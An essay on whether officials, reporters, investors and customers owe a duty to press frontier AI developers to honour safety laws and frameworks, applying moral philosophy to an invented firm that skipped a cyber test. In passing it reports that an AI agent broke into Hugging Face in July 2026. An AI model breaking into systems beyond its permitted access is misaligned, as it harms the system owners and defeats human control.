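# Whether regulators, journalists and investors owe a duty to press frontier AI developers on safety

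## What developers owe, who the outsiders are, and what pressing means

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. In late 2026 the best known are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI business. Microsoft, Amazon and the French company Mistral AI also offer general-purpose models, and China has strong developers too. Training a leading model takes so much computing power and money that few companies do it.

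Frontier AI developers have legal duties about safety and have made public promises about it. Whether they keep them depends partly on outsiders. An outsider is anyone who is not an employee, officer or director of the developer, such as an official, reporter, shareholder, lender or customer. Pressing a developer means using lawful means (an order, exposure, money or argument) to make it more likely to do what it owes. Few people doubt that outsiders may do this, but it is less settled whether any of them have a duty to.

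### What the developers owe

In the United States, the safety laws written for frontier developers are state laws. California, New York and Illinois have enacted them, according to AEI's think-tank study *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Members of Congress have circulated but not formally introduced a draft that would override state laws on AI-model development for three years, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026).

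California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026 to developers of models that take more than 10^26 computing operations to train. Its heavier duties fall on "large" developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue including affiliates, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework, which sets out the dangers the developer tests for and what it will do when it finds them. The framework must cover, among other things, the thresholds at which a capability counts as dangerous, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased models, and the risks of using models inside the company. The developer must also send the state summaries of its assessments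 of the risks from internal use, by default every three months.

The statute lists no compulsory tests. To comply with this part of the law, a developer must follow its own framework, whether that framework is weak or strict. It may rewrite the framework, provided it publishes any material change with a justification within 30 days. It may not make a materially false or misleading statement about its compliance, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

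An alarming event can therefore fall outside the law. In July 2026 an agent running on two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the break-in. Governor Gavin Newsom had earlier vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final text in March 2026. The last amendments brought it closer to California's law but left some marked differences, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law-firm alert. IRMI, a publisher on risk and insurance, explains that the act uses the same computing threshold as California's law and covers any frontier model that a company develops, deploys or operates even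 partly in New York. Large developers must register with the state by the day the act takes effect, EconoTimes reported in *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

The statements of intent in the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* both say that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care". A statement of intent is a poor basis for a lawsuit, but this one implies that a developer could obey every numbered duty and still fall short of due care.

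The European Union's AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). The duties date from August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them, including through fines, since 2 August 2026. Every provider must document its models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training material. Providers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists chemical and biological incidents, cyber offence and loss of control among these risks. Other parts of the AI Act have been delayed. Rules for certain high-risk systems will now apply from December 2027 or August 2028, according to Xinhua's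 *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

Developers have also made promises that no statute requires. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that the company was "unilaterally committing" to give independent evaluators ongoing access like that of employees, including offices, badges and company laptops. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI called this a "great idea" on social media and said OpenAI would follow. Outsiders could check whether Anthropic provided the access it described. OpenAI's promise would be harder to check because the reported reply gave no terms or date.

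A voluntary code can fall between a promise and a law. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models gives companies a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the code, X signed only its safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign.

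Safety frameworks began as promises too. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts twelve companies that published or updated one in 2025, when most risk management in the industry was still voluntary. Under California's SB 53, the same sentence in a framework can now be a legal duty for one company and only a promise for another, depending on the company's size and whether the law reaches it. A promise to the public is also weaker than a private contract because there is often no particular person with both the right and the motive to insist on it.

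### How outsiders differ from employees

An engineer at the company can see that a test did not run, but an outsider usually sees only what the company publishes, and SB 53 lets a developer black out trade secrets and security details. Officials may not see much more than the public does. The Next Web reported that the Commission sought access to Anthropic's Mythos model for months before the company agreed in June 2026. Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post, according to an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入"实质执法"阶段*).

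The companies also hold much of the relevant technical knowledge, as Ziosi and colleagues (2026) observe in *Trust but Verify*. The paper presents SB 53 as a response in which the companies design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence, and public bodies check it. Public bodies have few staff for such checks. A Commission official told Soares that the EU's AI Office had 145 staff in July 2026, including 34 in the regulation and compliance team and 38 in the AI safety team.

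An employee can refuse a task or take a complaint to a manager, and a senior one may be able to delay a release, but all employees answer to the company. Outsiders do not answer to it, and although some can give it orders it must obey, most have no authority over it.

An employee who speaks out also risks losing a salary, shares and a career in a small industry. SB 53 offers whistleblowers some protection, but Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. Outsiders generally risk less. A reporter may face a lawsuit, a fund manager may face angry clients, and officials may face threats from other governments. President Trump, for example, threatened the EU with tariffs after it fined Google in July 2026 under a different law. Outsiders therefore have less reason than employees to cite personal risk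 as an excuse for staying silent, though they can more plausibly say they didn't know about a problem.

An evaluator with a company badge and laptop is still an outsider, even though they see the work as an employee does. Employees matter to outsiders mainly as sources, and the Commission has opened a confidential channel for people who work with AI providers to report violations.

### Orders, exposure, money and argument

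The lawful means of pressing a developer fall into four groups.

| Means | What it includes | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Orders | Passing laws, investigating, suing, writing technical standards into law | Legislators, regulators, courts, people with a legal claim |
| Exposure | Publishing documents, test results or comparisons between companies; filing complaints | Reporters, researchers, customers |
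| Money | Setting conditions on investment or loans; voting or selling shares; withholding chips, data or cloud computing; cancelling purchases; pricing or refusing insurance | Investors, lenders, suppliers, buyers, insurers |
| Argument | Supplying evidence, spreading ideas, giving or withholding respect | Researchers, advisers, friends, the public |

Only an order can oblige a company to act. Exposure and money change what the company gains or loses, and argument, when it works, changes what the people inside it believe. These means often occur together. A lawsuit can make internal documents public even if the plaintiff loses, and a news story can give a regulator grounds to investigate.

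People with a financial tie to the company can use it through exit or voice. Exit means leaving, by selling the shares, cancelling the subscription or refusing the loan. Voice means staying and trying to change the company by voting, asking or complaining. Both have more effect when the company can't easily replace the person, so a maker of specialised chips with few competitors has far more influence than a single subscriber. Insurers can make safer practice cheaper, but insurance is no use against a catastrophe that leaves nobody alive to collect the payout.

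Several other ways of influencing a developer are not pressing in this sense. Someone who takes a job there is no longer an outsider. Building a monitoring tool for the company, or collaborating with it on research, may make its models safer but demands nothing of it. A rival may force it to raise or lower its standards just by competing. Graduates who turn down its job offers come closer to pressing, since they withhold something the company badly wants and can say why.

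### The vocabulary of duty

A duty is something a person is morally or legally required to do, and it is wrong to leave it undone without good reason. Someone who borrows a neighbour's ladder, for example, has a duty to return it. Most duties are pro tanto (Latin for "to that extent"), which means they have weight but stronger considerations can outweigh them. A man who has promised to meet a friend for lunch may break the promise to take an injured cyclist to hospital, but he owes the friend an apology because the promise still counted for something.

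A role duty comes with a job or office. A lifeguard, for example, has a duty to watch the swimmers that other people on the beach don't have. A general duty is one people have whatever their job, such as raising the alarm when they see smoke in a stairwell.

A second-order duty is a duty to get someone else to do what they already owe. If a teenager breaks a neighbour's window, the teenager should pay for it, and the parents should make sure that happens. The word "already" matters for AI because outsiders can ask a company either to make a new commitment or to keep an old one. Asking Meta to sign the EU's voluntary code is asking for a new commitment. Asking a company to follow its own framework is easier to defend, because the company has itself decided what it ought to do.

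Leverage is the power to change another party's conduct by altering what it gains, loses or is permitted to do. A homeowner who holds back the last payment until the builder fixes the roof has leverage over the builder. Parents have leverage over a teenager and, as parents, a responsibility to use it. People and companies outside a frontier developer often have only one of the two. A chip supplier may have great leverage over the developer but no formal responsibility for safety, and a safety researcher may feel strongly responsible without having any leverage.

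Harms also differ in how many people contribute to them. A factory that poisons a river is a concentrated source of harm, meaning that a few decision-makers each contribute a lot. Car exhaust is a diffuse source because millions of drivers each contribute very little. Frontier AI is a concentrated source if one counts the companies that train the models, but part of their revenue comes from a great many subscribers who each pay a small sum.

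### The case of Firm A

Firm A, an invented company, is a large frontier developer under California law, and its shares trade on a stock exchange. (Anthropic and OpenAI were still preparing to sell shares to the public in September 2026, ABC News reported.) In its published framework, Firm A promises to test every model for the ability to carry out cyberattacks before anyone at the company uses it. Staff in a hurry once used a new model without running the test. Nobody knows of any harm that followed, and the company has said nothing about skipping the test.

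Because the promise is in Firm A's framework, skipping the test looks like a breach of the firm's duty to comply with that framework. If Firm A had made the promise only in a blog post, that duty would not apply. A later claim that it tests every model could still be unlawful, as a misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk.

Four outsiders could act. A state enforcement lawyer can take the company to court but has not heard about the missed test. A reporter has a leaked memo that describes it but cannot force the company to do anything. A pension fund manager holds 0.1% of the shares. If Firm A were worth $500 billion, that stake would be worth $500 million, a large sum for the pensioners, but it would carry little weight in a shareholder vote. The manager also has a fiduciary duty, which is a legal duty to act for the benefit of the people whose money the fund holds. An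 ordinary subscriber can cancel or complain.

Whether anyone has a duty to press Firm A, who has it, and whether acting on it would work are three separate questions. Someone may agree that somebody ought to make Firm A run its tests and still think the job belongs to the lawyer alone, because the state pays the lawyer to do it. Others may think it falls first to the reporter, who is the only one of the four who knows. The reporter's story may also be pivotal, meaning that the outcome would have been different without it. The subscriber's cancellation almost certainly would not be pivotal, and it is disputed whether a person can have a duty to do something that will change nothing. Being able to succeed does not prove a duty either, since Firm A's chip supplier might be able to make it comply within a week, and it would take a further argument to show that the supplier owes this to anyone.

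## Philosophical arguments that outsiders have a duty to act

Philosophers have long argued about what people owe when others fail in their duties, mostly with poverty, refugees and climate change in mind. Much of that work also applies to Firm A, because someone has failed in a duty, strangers may suffer for it, and other people have to decide whether to step in.

### Power over those who fail to comply

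The political philosopher Simon Caney made the argument that fits Firm A most closely. His article "Two Kinds of Climate Justice" (2014) distinguishes between asking how to share the burden of stopping climate change fairly and asking what it would take to protect the people climate change will harm. The second question leads to second-order responsibilities, because protecting people often means getting someone else to comply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Climate Justice* traces the distinction to the philosopher Onora O'Neill and gives the examples of a government taxing carbon and a city making cycling easier, both of which induce others to cut their emissions.

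Applied to frontier developers, the argument runs as follows.

1. A developer owes it to the public to take certain safety measures.
2. It is not taking them, or probably won't unless someone makes it.
3. Anyone who can make compliance more likely at a reasonable cost has a pro tanto duty to do so, and the duty grows with the power.
4. Some outsiders can do this.
5. So those outsiders have a pro tanto duty to press the developer.

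The third premise needs the most scrutiny, because it would turn the chip supplier's power over Firm A into a duty to act. Caney (2016), in *The Struggle for Climate Justice in a Non-Ideal World*, points out that when some people default on a duty, they must leave a shortfall. Either the people the duty protects get less than they are entitled to, or someone else does more than their share. When an outsider can prevent the harm with little sacrifice, it is hard to justify leaving the whole shortfall with the victims. The argument for a duty weakens as the sacrifice grows.

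Of the four outsiders, the enforcement lawyer would have the most power if she knew of the missed test, and the subscriber has the least. The reporter's power comes entirely from the memo. The fund manager can question the board and look for other concerned shareholders. Timing also matters, because, as Caney notes, some opportunities pass, such as when a power plant reaches the end of its life and a country must choose what to build next. The manager's opportunity might be the weeks before Firm A's annual meeting, and the reporter's might be the weeks before the company sells the untested model to the public.

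The duty also has a negative version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia describes as a duty not to thwart or undermine efforts to deal with the problem. It mentions fossil fuel companies that have worked against climate policy. A pension fund that votes down a proposal for independent checks on Firm A's testing may breach this duty even if it had no duty to make the proposal. Nearly everyone can comply with the negative version, since it usually requires no work.

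### Vulnerability and rescue

In *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985), Robert Goodin argued that a person has special responsibilities to their children, clients and friends because these people are particularly vulnerable to that person's actions. If so, the same responsibility should arise wherever there is the same vulnerability, including between strangers.

1. If one person's interests are vulnerable to another's choices, the second person has a responsibility to protect them.
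2. The responsibility is greater the more those choices affect the first person's interests.
3. The people whom an untested model could harm cannot make Firm A test it, and depend on the few outsiders who can.
4. So those outsiders have a responsibility to press Firm A.

Some evidence supports the third premise. Experts consulted for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) judged AI users and the general public the most vulnerable to AI risks. They assigned the most responsibility for addressing those risks to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. Their opinion suggests that the people most exposed to the risks lack the means to do much about them, though it does not settle who has a duty to act.

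Goodin's argument applies especially to the reporter. As long as nobody else outside Firm A has the memo, the public depends on the reporter for news of the missed test. The leaker is also vulnerable to the reporter, since a careless story could identify them. The reporter may therefore have to leave out identifying details, or wait until a second source confirms them.

The fund manager's position is harder because the public is slightly vulnerable to how the manager uses a 0.1% stake, but the pensioners are far more vulnerable to how the manager invests their savings. On Goodin's principle, the manager therefore has a stronger responsibility to the pensioners. The manager should press Firm A in ways that put little of the pensioners' money at risk, and would need a much better reason to sell the whole stake at a loss.

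Peter Singer's principle applies even without a relationship of dependence. In "Famine, Affluence, and Morality" (1972), he imagined someone walking past a shallow pond in which a child is drowning. Wading in would ruin the walker's clothes, but it would plainly be wrong to walk on.

1. If people can prevent something very bad without giving up anything of comparable moral importance, they ought to do so.
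2. A cyberattack carried out with an untested model could be very bad.
3. An outsider can make such an attack less likely by pressing Firm A, and gives up nothing comparable.
4. So the outsider ought to press Firm A.

The child will drown without help, whereas nobody knows whether Firm A's model will ever hurt anyone. One can still apply Singer's principle by counting a chance of saving a life as a fraction of a life saved. Suppose, with invented figures, that the untested model creates a 1-in-1,000 chance of an attack that would kill 100 people, or 0.1 deaths on average. If a news story led Firm A to run the test, and this halved the risk, the story would save 0.05 lives on average, equivalent to a one-in-twenty chance of rescuing one person. Two weeks of a reporter's time would be a small sacrifice for that. If the chance of the attack were 1 in 10 million, the same story would save 0.000005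 lives on average, and the reporter could probably do more good with another story. Applying the principle therefore requires an estimate of the risk, which will be rough when nobody has run the test.

### Connections to the wrong

A passer-by at the pond has no connection with the child. Other philosophers think that connections are what turn a general wish to help into a particular person's duty. David Miller developed a "connection theory" to decide which nations should relieve suffering elsewhere. Brooks, in *Remedial Responsibilities Beyond Nations*, sets out the theory and argues that Miller was wrong to confine it to nations, since a church or a profession can also bind people together in the way that matters. The theory can be put like this:

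1. When people are suffering and someone could relieve it, it is intolerable to hold nobody responsible for doing so.
2. Several kinds of connection can make a person or group responsible.
3. No kind always outranks the others, so one has to weigh them in each case.
4. So responsibility falls on those who have the weightiest connections overall.

Collins (2016), in *Distributing States' Duties*, defines six such connections. The right-hand column applies them to the four outsiders.

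| Connection | Meaning | Outsiders who have it |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | Contributed to the situation, even innocently | Subscriber, through fees; manager, faintly |
| Outcome | The situation is a result of one's own agency, perhaps without blame | None clearly |
| Moral | Is to blame for the situation | None |
| Capacity | Is especially able to put it right | Lawyer; reporter |
| Benefit | Gains from it | Manager, for the pensioners; perhaps subscriber |
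| Community | Has a relationship of association with the people affected | Lawyer, who acts for the state's residents |

Firm A has nearly every connection on the list, so on Miller's theory it comes first. The theory also ranks the lawyer and the reporter ahead of the subscriber, but how far ahead is a matter of judgement. Brooks reports Miller's view that "there is no algorithm" for weighing one connection against another, and that people must rely on their intuitions. Two sensible people could apply the theory and disagree about whether the manager's profits matter more than the reporter's knowledge.

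Another difficulty is that Miller was writing about suffering that already exists, while the missed test has hurt nobody as far as anyone knows. Applying the theory to Firm A requires treating exposure to an unchecked risk as something that needs a remedy. That is reasonable if the risk is serious, but it goes beyond Miller's argument.

In *Responsibility and Global Justice* (2005), Iris Marion Young discusses the poor working conditions of garment workers in many countries. One American retailer, J.C. Penney, had more than 2,000 suppliers in over 80 countries. A factory manager could say that competitors forced wages down, and a shopper could say that the factory was not their concern. Young called the usual way of determining fault the "liability model" and proposed a "social connection model" alongside it.

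1. Some injustices come from very many people pursuing their own ends within accepted rules, and nobody can trace which person caused which part.
2. Everyone whose actions contribute to such a process shares responsibility for changing it, even if they are not to blame.
3. Investors, customers, officials and the press all contribute to the conditions in which developers hurry to release new models.
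4. So they all share responsibility for changing those conditions, and can meet it only by working with others.

The third premise is my adaptation in spirit of Young's clothing example, and it is open to challenge.

Investors, who fund AI developers, play a more obvious part in the rush to compete than regulators or journalists do. Regulators write the rules under which developers compete, and journalists may add to the rush by covering each launch as a race.

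Young's model does not fit the missed test very well, because one identifiable company broke one identifiable rule, and Young kept the liability model for such cases. A company worth $500 billion also cannot claim that it lacked the money to comply, as a small clothing subcontractor near insolvency might. Her model is more useful for examining why staff were in such a hurry and why the law lets a developer decide which tests to promise. Punishing Firm A would change neither of these background conditions.

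The 2005 paper did not work out how much each person should do. Young later proposed four parameters for deciding:

- **Power** is the ability to influence the process. The lawyer has the most.
- **Privilege** means gaining from the process, and so being able to bear the cost of changing it. This picks out large investors more than pensioners on small incomes.
- **Interest** is a stake in seeing the process change. The subscriber has one as a member of the public whom a cyberattack could hurt, and Young thought that even victims shared responsibility for organising against an injustice.
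- **Collective ability** is the capacity to act through groups that already exist. A pension fund can approach other funds, while subscribers would have to organise from nothing.

The strength of this duty depends on what Young meant by responsibility. *Iris Marion Young's "Social Connection Model" of responsibility* (2016) explains that she meant political responsibility, not moral or legal responsibility. On this reading, shoppers do nothing morally wrong when they buy clothes, but they should still join the struggle to change how factories treat workers. McKeown's *Individuals as Agents of Justice* develops the same idea into a responsibility to take part in global civil society. A subscriber who ignored Firm A's missed test would therefore have neglected a political responsibility, but would not deserve blame in the way that Firm A does.

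The argument from complicity and benefit is less forgiving, and it applies to investors and customers before anyone else.

1. It is wrong to take part knowingly in someone else's wrongdoing, or to keep the gains from it.
2. Investors and customers take part in what a developer does by financing it, and some of them share in the gains.
3. They can end their part in a wrong by leaving, or use their position to try to stop it.
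4. So investors and customers who know of a breach owe exit or voice.

The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests that Christopher Kutz's work on complicity could support a duty not to participate in collective processes with unjust results. It also cites Tracy Isaacs, who argues that individuals should form associations and press for change.

The subscriber's monthly fee goes straight to Firm A. The pension fund probably bought its shares from another investor, in which case Firm A received none of the money, but the fund may gain more from the breach than the subscriber does. If skipping the test brought a launch forward and raised Firm A's value by 1%, or $5 billion, the fund's 0.1% stake gained $5 million. The fund's manager and the subscriber could be knowingly complicit only after the reporter's story appears. The lawyer and the reporter are not complicit unless, for example, the reporter's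 newspaper earns money by licensing its articles to Firm A.

Someone who has gained from a wrong may have to give up the gain or compensate the victims, but it doesn't follow that they must also press the wrongdoer to stop. The fund could give its $5 million to charity while Firm A went on skipping tests. The argument for a duty to press needs a further premise, that the fund will keep gaining as long as the breach continues, and so can honestly keep its shares only if it tries to end the breach.

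### Whether a company can have duties

All of these arguments assume that Firm A itself can have duties. If only its executives and engineers could have them, outsiders could not hold the company to any. Peter French argued in the 1970s and 1980s that a corporation can be a moral agent because its rules and chain of command turn individuals' acts into company decisions. Christian List and Philip Pettit made the point more precisely by showing that a group's decision can differ from what most of its members want.

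Suppose three executives at Firm A decide whether to release a model, and release requires both an adequate test and adequate safeguards. The first executive thinks the model has both, the second thinks it has only the test, and the third thinks it has only the safeguards. If they vote on each question separately, each passes two to one. The company then releases the model although two of the three executives think it should not, so there is a sense in which the decision is the company's but not that of most of the people who made it.

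Collins and Lawford-Smith (2015), in *Collectives' and Individuals' Obligations*, go further and argue that a group with its own procedure for making decisions can have the same kinds of obligation as a person, with the same strength. They consider six kinds: to keep promises, avoid causing harm, give up the benefits of injustice, favour those to whom one is close, help those in need and put right past harms. They ask what an agent must be like to have each obligation, and argue that being a group does not rule any of them out. Some groups will fail to qualify for the same reasons that some people do. Firm A can make promises, break them and cause harm, so it can owe the public the tests it promised.

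Parity also matters for organised outsiders, since newspapers and pension funds are groups with decision procedures too. A pension fund's purpose may affect what it should do all things considered, but it does not remove the fund's other obligations. Collins and Lawford-Smith reject the general form of the argument that a fund has no wider duties because it exists only to pay pensions. Singer has similarly said that an art gallery would breach its founding purpose by spending its money on the global poor.

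If Firm A fails to do its duty, that duty does not pass to outsiders. Collins's reply to critics of *Group Duties* gives three conditions for belonging to a group that can have duties. Members are committed to abide by the group's decision procedure, have inputs into it, and can act as the group when they carry out its results. A shareholder comes closest to meeting these conditions, because a vote is an input. But the pension fund has not agreed to carry out whatever Firm A decides, and its manager cannot act as Firm A the way an engineer running a test can. Members should use their roles to get the company to do its duty. Outsiders have no such role, so any duty they have to press Firm A must come from one of the other arguments.

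### Groups of outsiders

People often say that "investors" or "the public" should make AI companies behave. Stephanie Collins's book *Group Duties* (2019) gives a reason to be careful with such statements. It divides groups into three kinds, as Gendreau (2020), in a review of *Group Duties*, explains:

- A **collective** has a procedure for making decisions as a group and can respond to moral considerations. Firm A, a newspaper and a pension fund are collectives.
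- A **coalition** consists of people who share a goal and are willing to work together towards it, but have no such procedure. People who want frontier developers to honour their safety frameworks, and know that others want the same, could form one.
- A **combination** is any other set of people. Firm A's subscribers are a combination, since most of them have nothing in common except a bill.

A group can have duties of its own only if it is a collective. The subscribers are not one, so together they have no duty to press Firm A, though each may have a duty to respond to the others, aiming to get the result or to form a collective that can. Collins applies this to strangers on a beach who see someone drowning when no better-placed group is available. In Firm A's case, the state's enforcement office is better placed. If it knew of the breach and acted, subscribers would have little reason to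 organise.

Some philosophers disagree with Collins, including Olle Blomberg, whom she discusses in her reply to critics. He thinks the strangers on the beach can have a duty together, because each can ask "What should we do?" and then play a part. Collins answers that a person can also reason from a dog's point of view, and that this does not give the dog any duties. In practice, both sides want each stranger to help, and both would want subscribers to look for ways to act together if no one else would act.

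Sterri and Skjelbred, in *Automation and Its Discontents*, ask how people should act against the risk that advanced AI destroys humanity. They treat the "AI safety community", the loose network of people trying to prevent this, almost as a single agent whose members all follow the chosen strategy. They defend this simplification as a way to approach the harder question of what individuals should do when others do not cooperate. On Collins's account, the community is at most a coalition, so the duties would fall on its members and the organisations within it.

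Sterri and Skjelbred look to one kind of collective, the labour movement, for pressure on developers. They argue that sudden job losses from automation could unite workers across borders behind an enforceable international ban on frontier AI research, and that labour movements might coordinate between countries better than small safety organisations. Their argument is mainly about what would work, and it leaves open whether unions owe this to anyone. A ban also goes far beyond making Firm A keep its promise, and their strategy may involve letting automation speed up so that workers feel the harm, which they admit is ethically dubious. A union could press Firm A to run its tests without seeking a ban or letting automation speed up.

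### Objections and replies

**The arguments demand too much.** Someone with a pension and a phone has ties to hundreds of companies, some of which break safety rules. Young herself accepted that most people cannot work to change every unjust process they take part in, and critics have similarly objected that views like Singer's demand too much.

One reply is to limit the duty. Singer offered a weaker principle, which requires people to prevent something bad only when they can do so without giving up anything morally significant. Caney argues that those who have more than their fair share should take the lead, and that it may be unfair to ask anything of people who have far less. For the reporter, a reasonable limit might be to follow up some leaks and not others, but a reporter with memos about ten companies cannot fairly ignore all ten. The objection has least force against the enforcement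 lawyer, who is paid to do this work.

**Firm A should do its own duty, so nobody else has to make up for it.** The best-known version of this argument is in Miller's (2008) lectures on climate change, *Global Justice and Climate Change*. Miller imagines that countries have agreed on fair cuts in emissions and that some of them fail to comply. He argues that the others need not cut more to make up the difference, because it is unfair to ask anyone to do more than their share of a common task, and because a country that sees others making up for its failures has an incentive to do even less. He allows a possible exception when disaster is close, but even then he thinks a country that had done its share would not deserve the same criticism for refusing to do more.

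Zofia Stemplowska and Anja Karnein take the other side. In *Coercing Compliers to Do More Than One's Fair Share*, Stemplowska defends a "responsive view", on which people have an enforceable duty to do their fair share and, under certain further conditions, to take up the slack left by others. She writes about protecting refugees, who still need a safe place to live when some countries refuse to take them in. Karnein argues that what people owe to victims is separate from what is fair between those who share the burden. *Slack Taking and Burden Dumping* takes a middle position, on which people must take up the slack even though this is unfair to them, and those who fail to contribute wrong both them and the victims. Bajaj (2019), in *The weight of fairness*, notes that refusing to do more than one's share can show callous disregard for people in dire need.

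Stemplowska and Karnein have the stronger argument when the need is urgent. The unfairness is a complaint against those who defaulted, and it gives the victims no reason to accept less protection. But much of the dispute does not apply to pressing, because an outsider who presses Firm A is not running the missed test on its behalf. Caney distinguishes two responses to non-compliance, taking on the defaulter's work and changing incentives so that fewer parties default. Miller's worry about incentives favours the second, because a company that expects exposure has more reason to run its tests. Miller also thought that countries which comply with a climate agreement could reasonably make their trade deals conditional on others meeting their targets.

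The same problem arises among the outsiders if the lawyer learns of the breach and does nothing. The reporter, the manager and the subscriber must then decide whether to take up *her* slack. Miller's complaint about fairness has more force here, because they would be giving their own time to a job that the state pays someone else to do. If the risk is serious, the reporter should still publish, and the story could include the lawyer's failure to act.

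Outsiders often cannot tell whether a developer is in breach, and people are not usually to blame for failing to act on what they could not have known. But some steps require less evidence than others. In *Applying the Contribution Principle*, Barry (2005) considers people who are unsure whether they have contributed to severe deprivation. He argues that the standards of proof for deciding their ethical responsibilities should differ greatly from those of criminal and even civil courts, where wrongly holding someone responsible is a greater worry.

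How sure an outsider should be before acting depends on how much harm each possible mistake would do. Let *p* be the chance that Firm A is in breach, *B* the harm of ignoring a real breach, and *C* the harm of acting against an innocent company. Acting does more good than harm on average if *p* × *B* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*, or equivalently if *p* is greater than *C* / (*B* + *C*). If acting wrongly would do a quarter as much harm as ignoring a real breach, any chance above 20% is enough. If it would do nine times as much harm, the outsider should be more than 90% sure.

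A polite question does almost no harm if Firm A is innocent, so even very thin evidence is enough for the manager to ask whether the company ran every test it promised. The lawyer can ask too, without having seen the memo. Publishing an accusation requires stronger evidence, so the reporter should first check that the memo is genuine and give Firm A a chance to answer. Going to court requires stronger evidence still. Uncertainty therefore changes what an outsider ought to do first, but it rarely justifies doing nothing.

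The ratings below apply the arguments to Firm A and are not the philosophers' own. Only a serious reason can outweigh a strong duty, while ordinary commitments may outweigh a moderate one. A weak duty requires only steps that involve almost no sacrifice.

| Argument | Enforcement lawyer | Reporter with the memo | Fund manager | Subscriber |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power (Caney) | Strong once she knows; before that, a duty to ask | Strong | Moderate | Weak |
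| Vulnerability (Goodin) | Strong once she knows | Strong, with a duty to protect the source | Moderate, limited by the pensioners' dependence | Weak |
| Rescue (Singer) | Strong if the risk is serious | Strong if the risk is serious | Moderate | Weak |
| Connection (Miller) | Moderate to strong, through capacity and community | Moderate, through capacity | Moderate, through benefit | Weak |
| Social connection (Young) | Moderate, political | Moderate, political | Moderate, political | Weak alone, moderate with others; political |
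| Complicity and benefit | None | None, unless the newspaper profits from Firm A | Moderate once the manager knows | Moderate once the subscriber knows |

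## Whether it matters that the danger comes from a few companies

On almost every argument, the subscriber has the weakest duty to press Firm A, mainly because one customer among millions can change so little. Philosophers call this the inefficacy problem, or the problem of collective impact, and they have studied it mostly in cases where the harm comes from many small sources, such as car exhaust.

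### One drive in a petrol car

In *It's Not My Fault*, Sinnott-Armstrong (2005) asked whether it is wrong to drive a gas-guzzling car on a Sunday afternoon just for fun. He surveyed the moral principles that might forbid it and found none he could defend. Even the most obvious one, that people should not cause harm, does not rule it out. A single drive is neither enough to cause climate change nor necessary for it, and the climate would be the same if the driver had stayed at home. *What's Wrong with Joyguzzling?* (Kingston and Sinnott-Armstrong 2018) later defended the conclusion against several objections, including that such a drive shows a vice or uses more than the driver's fair share of emissions.

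The philosopher Sandberg quotes Sinnott-Armstrong's view that individuals should work to change the law, even though they neither cause climate change nor have to fix it themselves.

Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, answered arguments of this kind with the example of a butcher who orders another crate of 25 chickens whenever customers have bought 25. Most purchases change nothing, but each customer has a 1-in-25 chance of triggering an order that makes 25 more chickens suffer. On average, then, a purchase causes the suffering of one chicken. In general, an act with a 1-in-*k* chance of triggering *k* units of harm has an expected effect of (1/*k*) × *k* = 1 unit. The crate size cancels out, so the customer doesn't need to know it.

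Kagan refined this by noting that a customer makes a difference only when the day's total is an exact multiple of 25, and the chance of that is still about 1 in 25. If 67 people buy a chicken on the same day, the butcher orders two crates, and would have ordered two if any one of them had stayed away. If exactly 75 people buy one, any one of them could have prevented the third order by staying away. John Broome estimates the expected harm of a drive in an SUV at about $1, according to Venkatesh (2023), in *Inefficacy, Pre-emption and Structural Injustice*.

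The weak point is the assumption that every total is about equally likely. In *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, Budolfson (2018) imagines Richard, who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts a month and sells between 14,000 and 16,000. He will print 25,000 next month only if he sells more than 18,000 this month. One more sale could in theory make him print 5,000 more shirts, but the chance that a particular customer's purchase is number 18,001 is far below 1 in 5,000, so the expected effect of buying a shirt is close to zero. Budolfson thinks real supply chains contain similar buffers, such as unsold meat that shops pass on for dog food. How far the total is from the tipping point usually matters much more than how many people are involved.

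*When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020), a blog post, replies that a buffer big enough to absorb one person's boycott may also absorb the boycott of everyone willing to join. If 500 people would boycott Richard's shirts and he would not notice 500 missing sales, the boycott is pointless for the group as well as for each member, which removes the paradox but gives nobody a reason to act.

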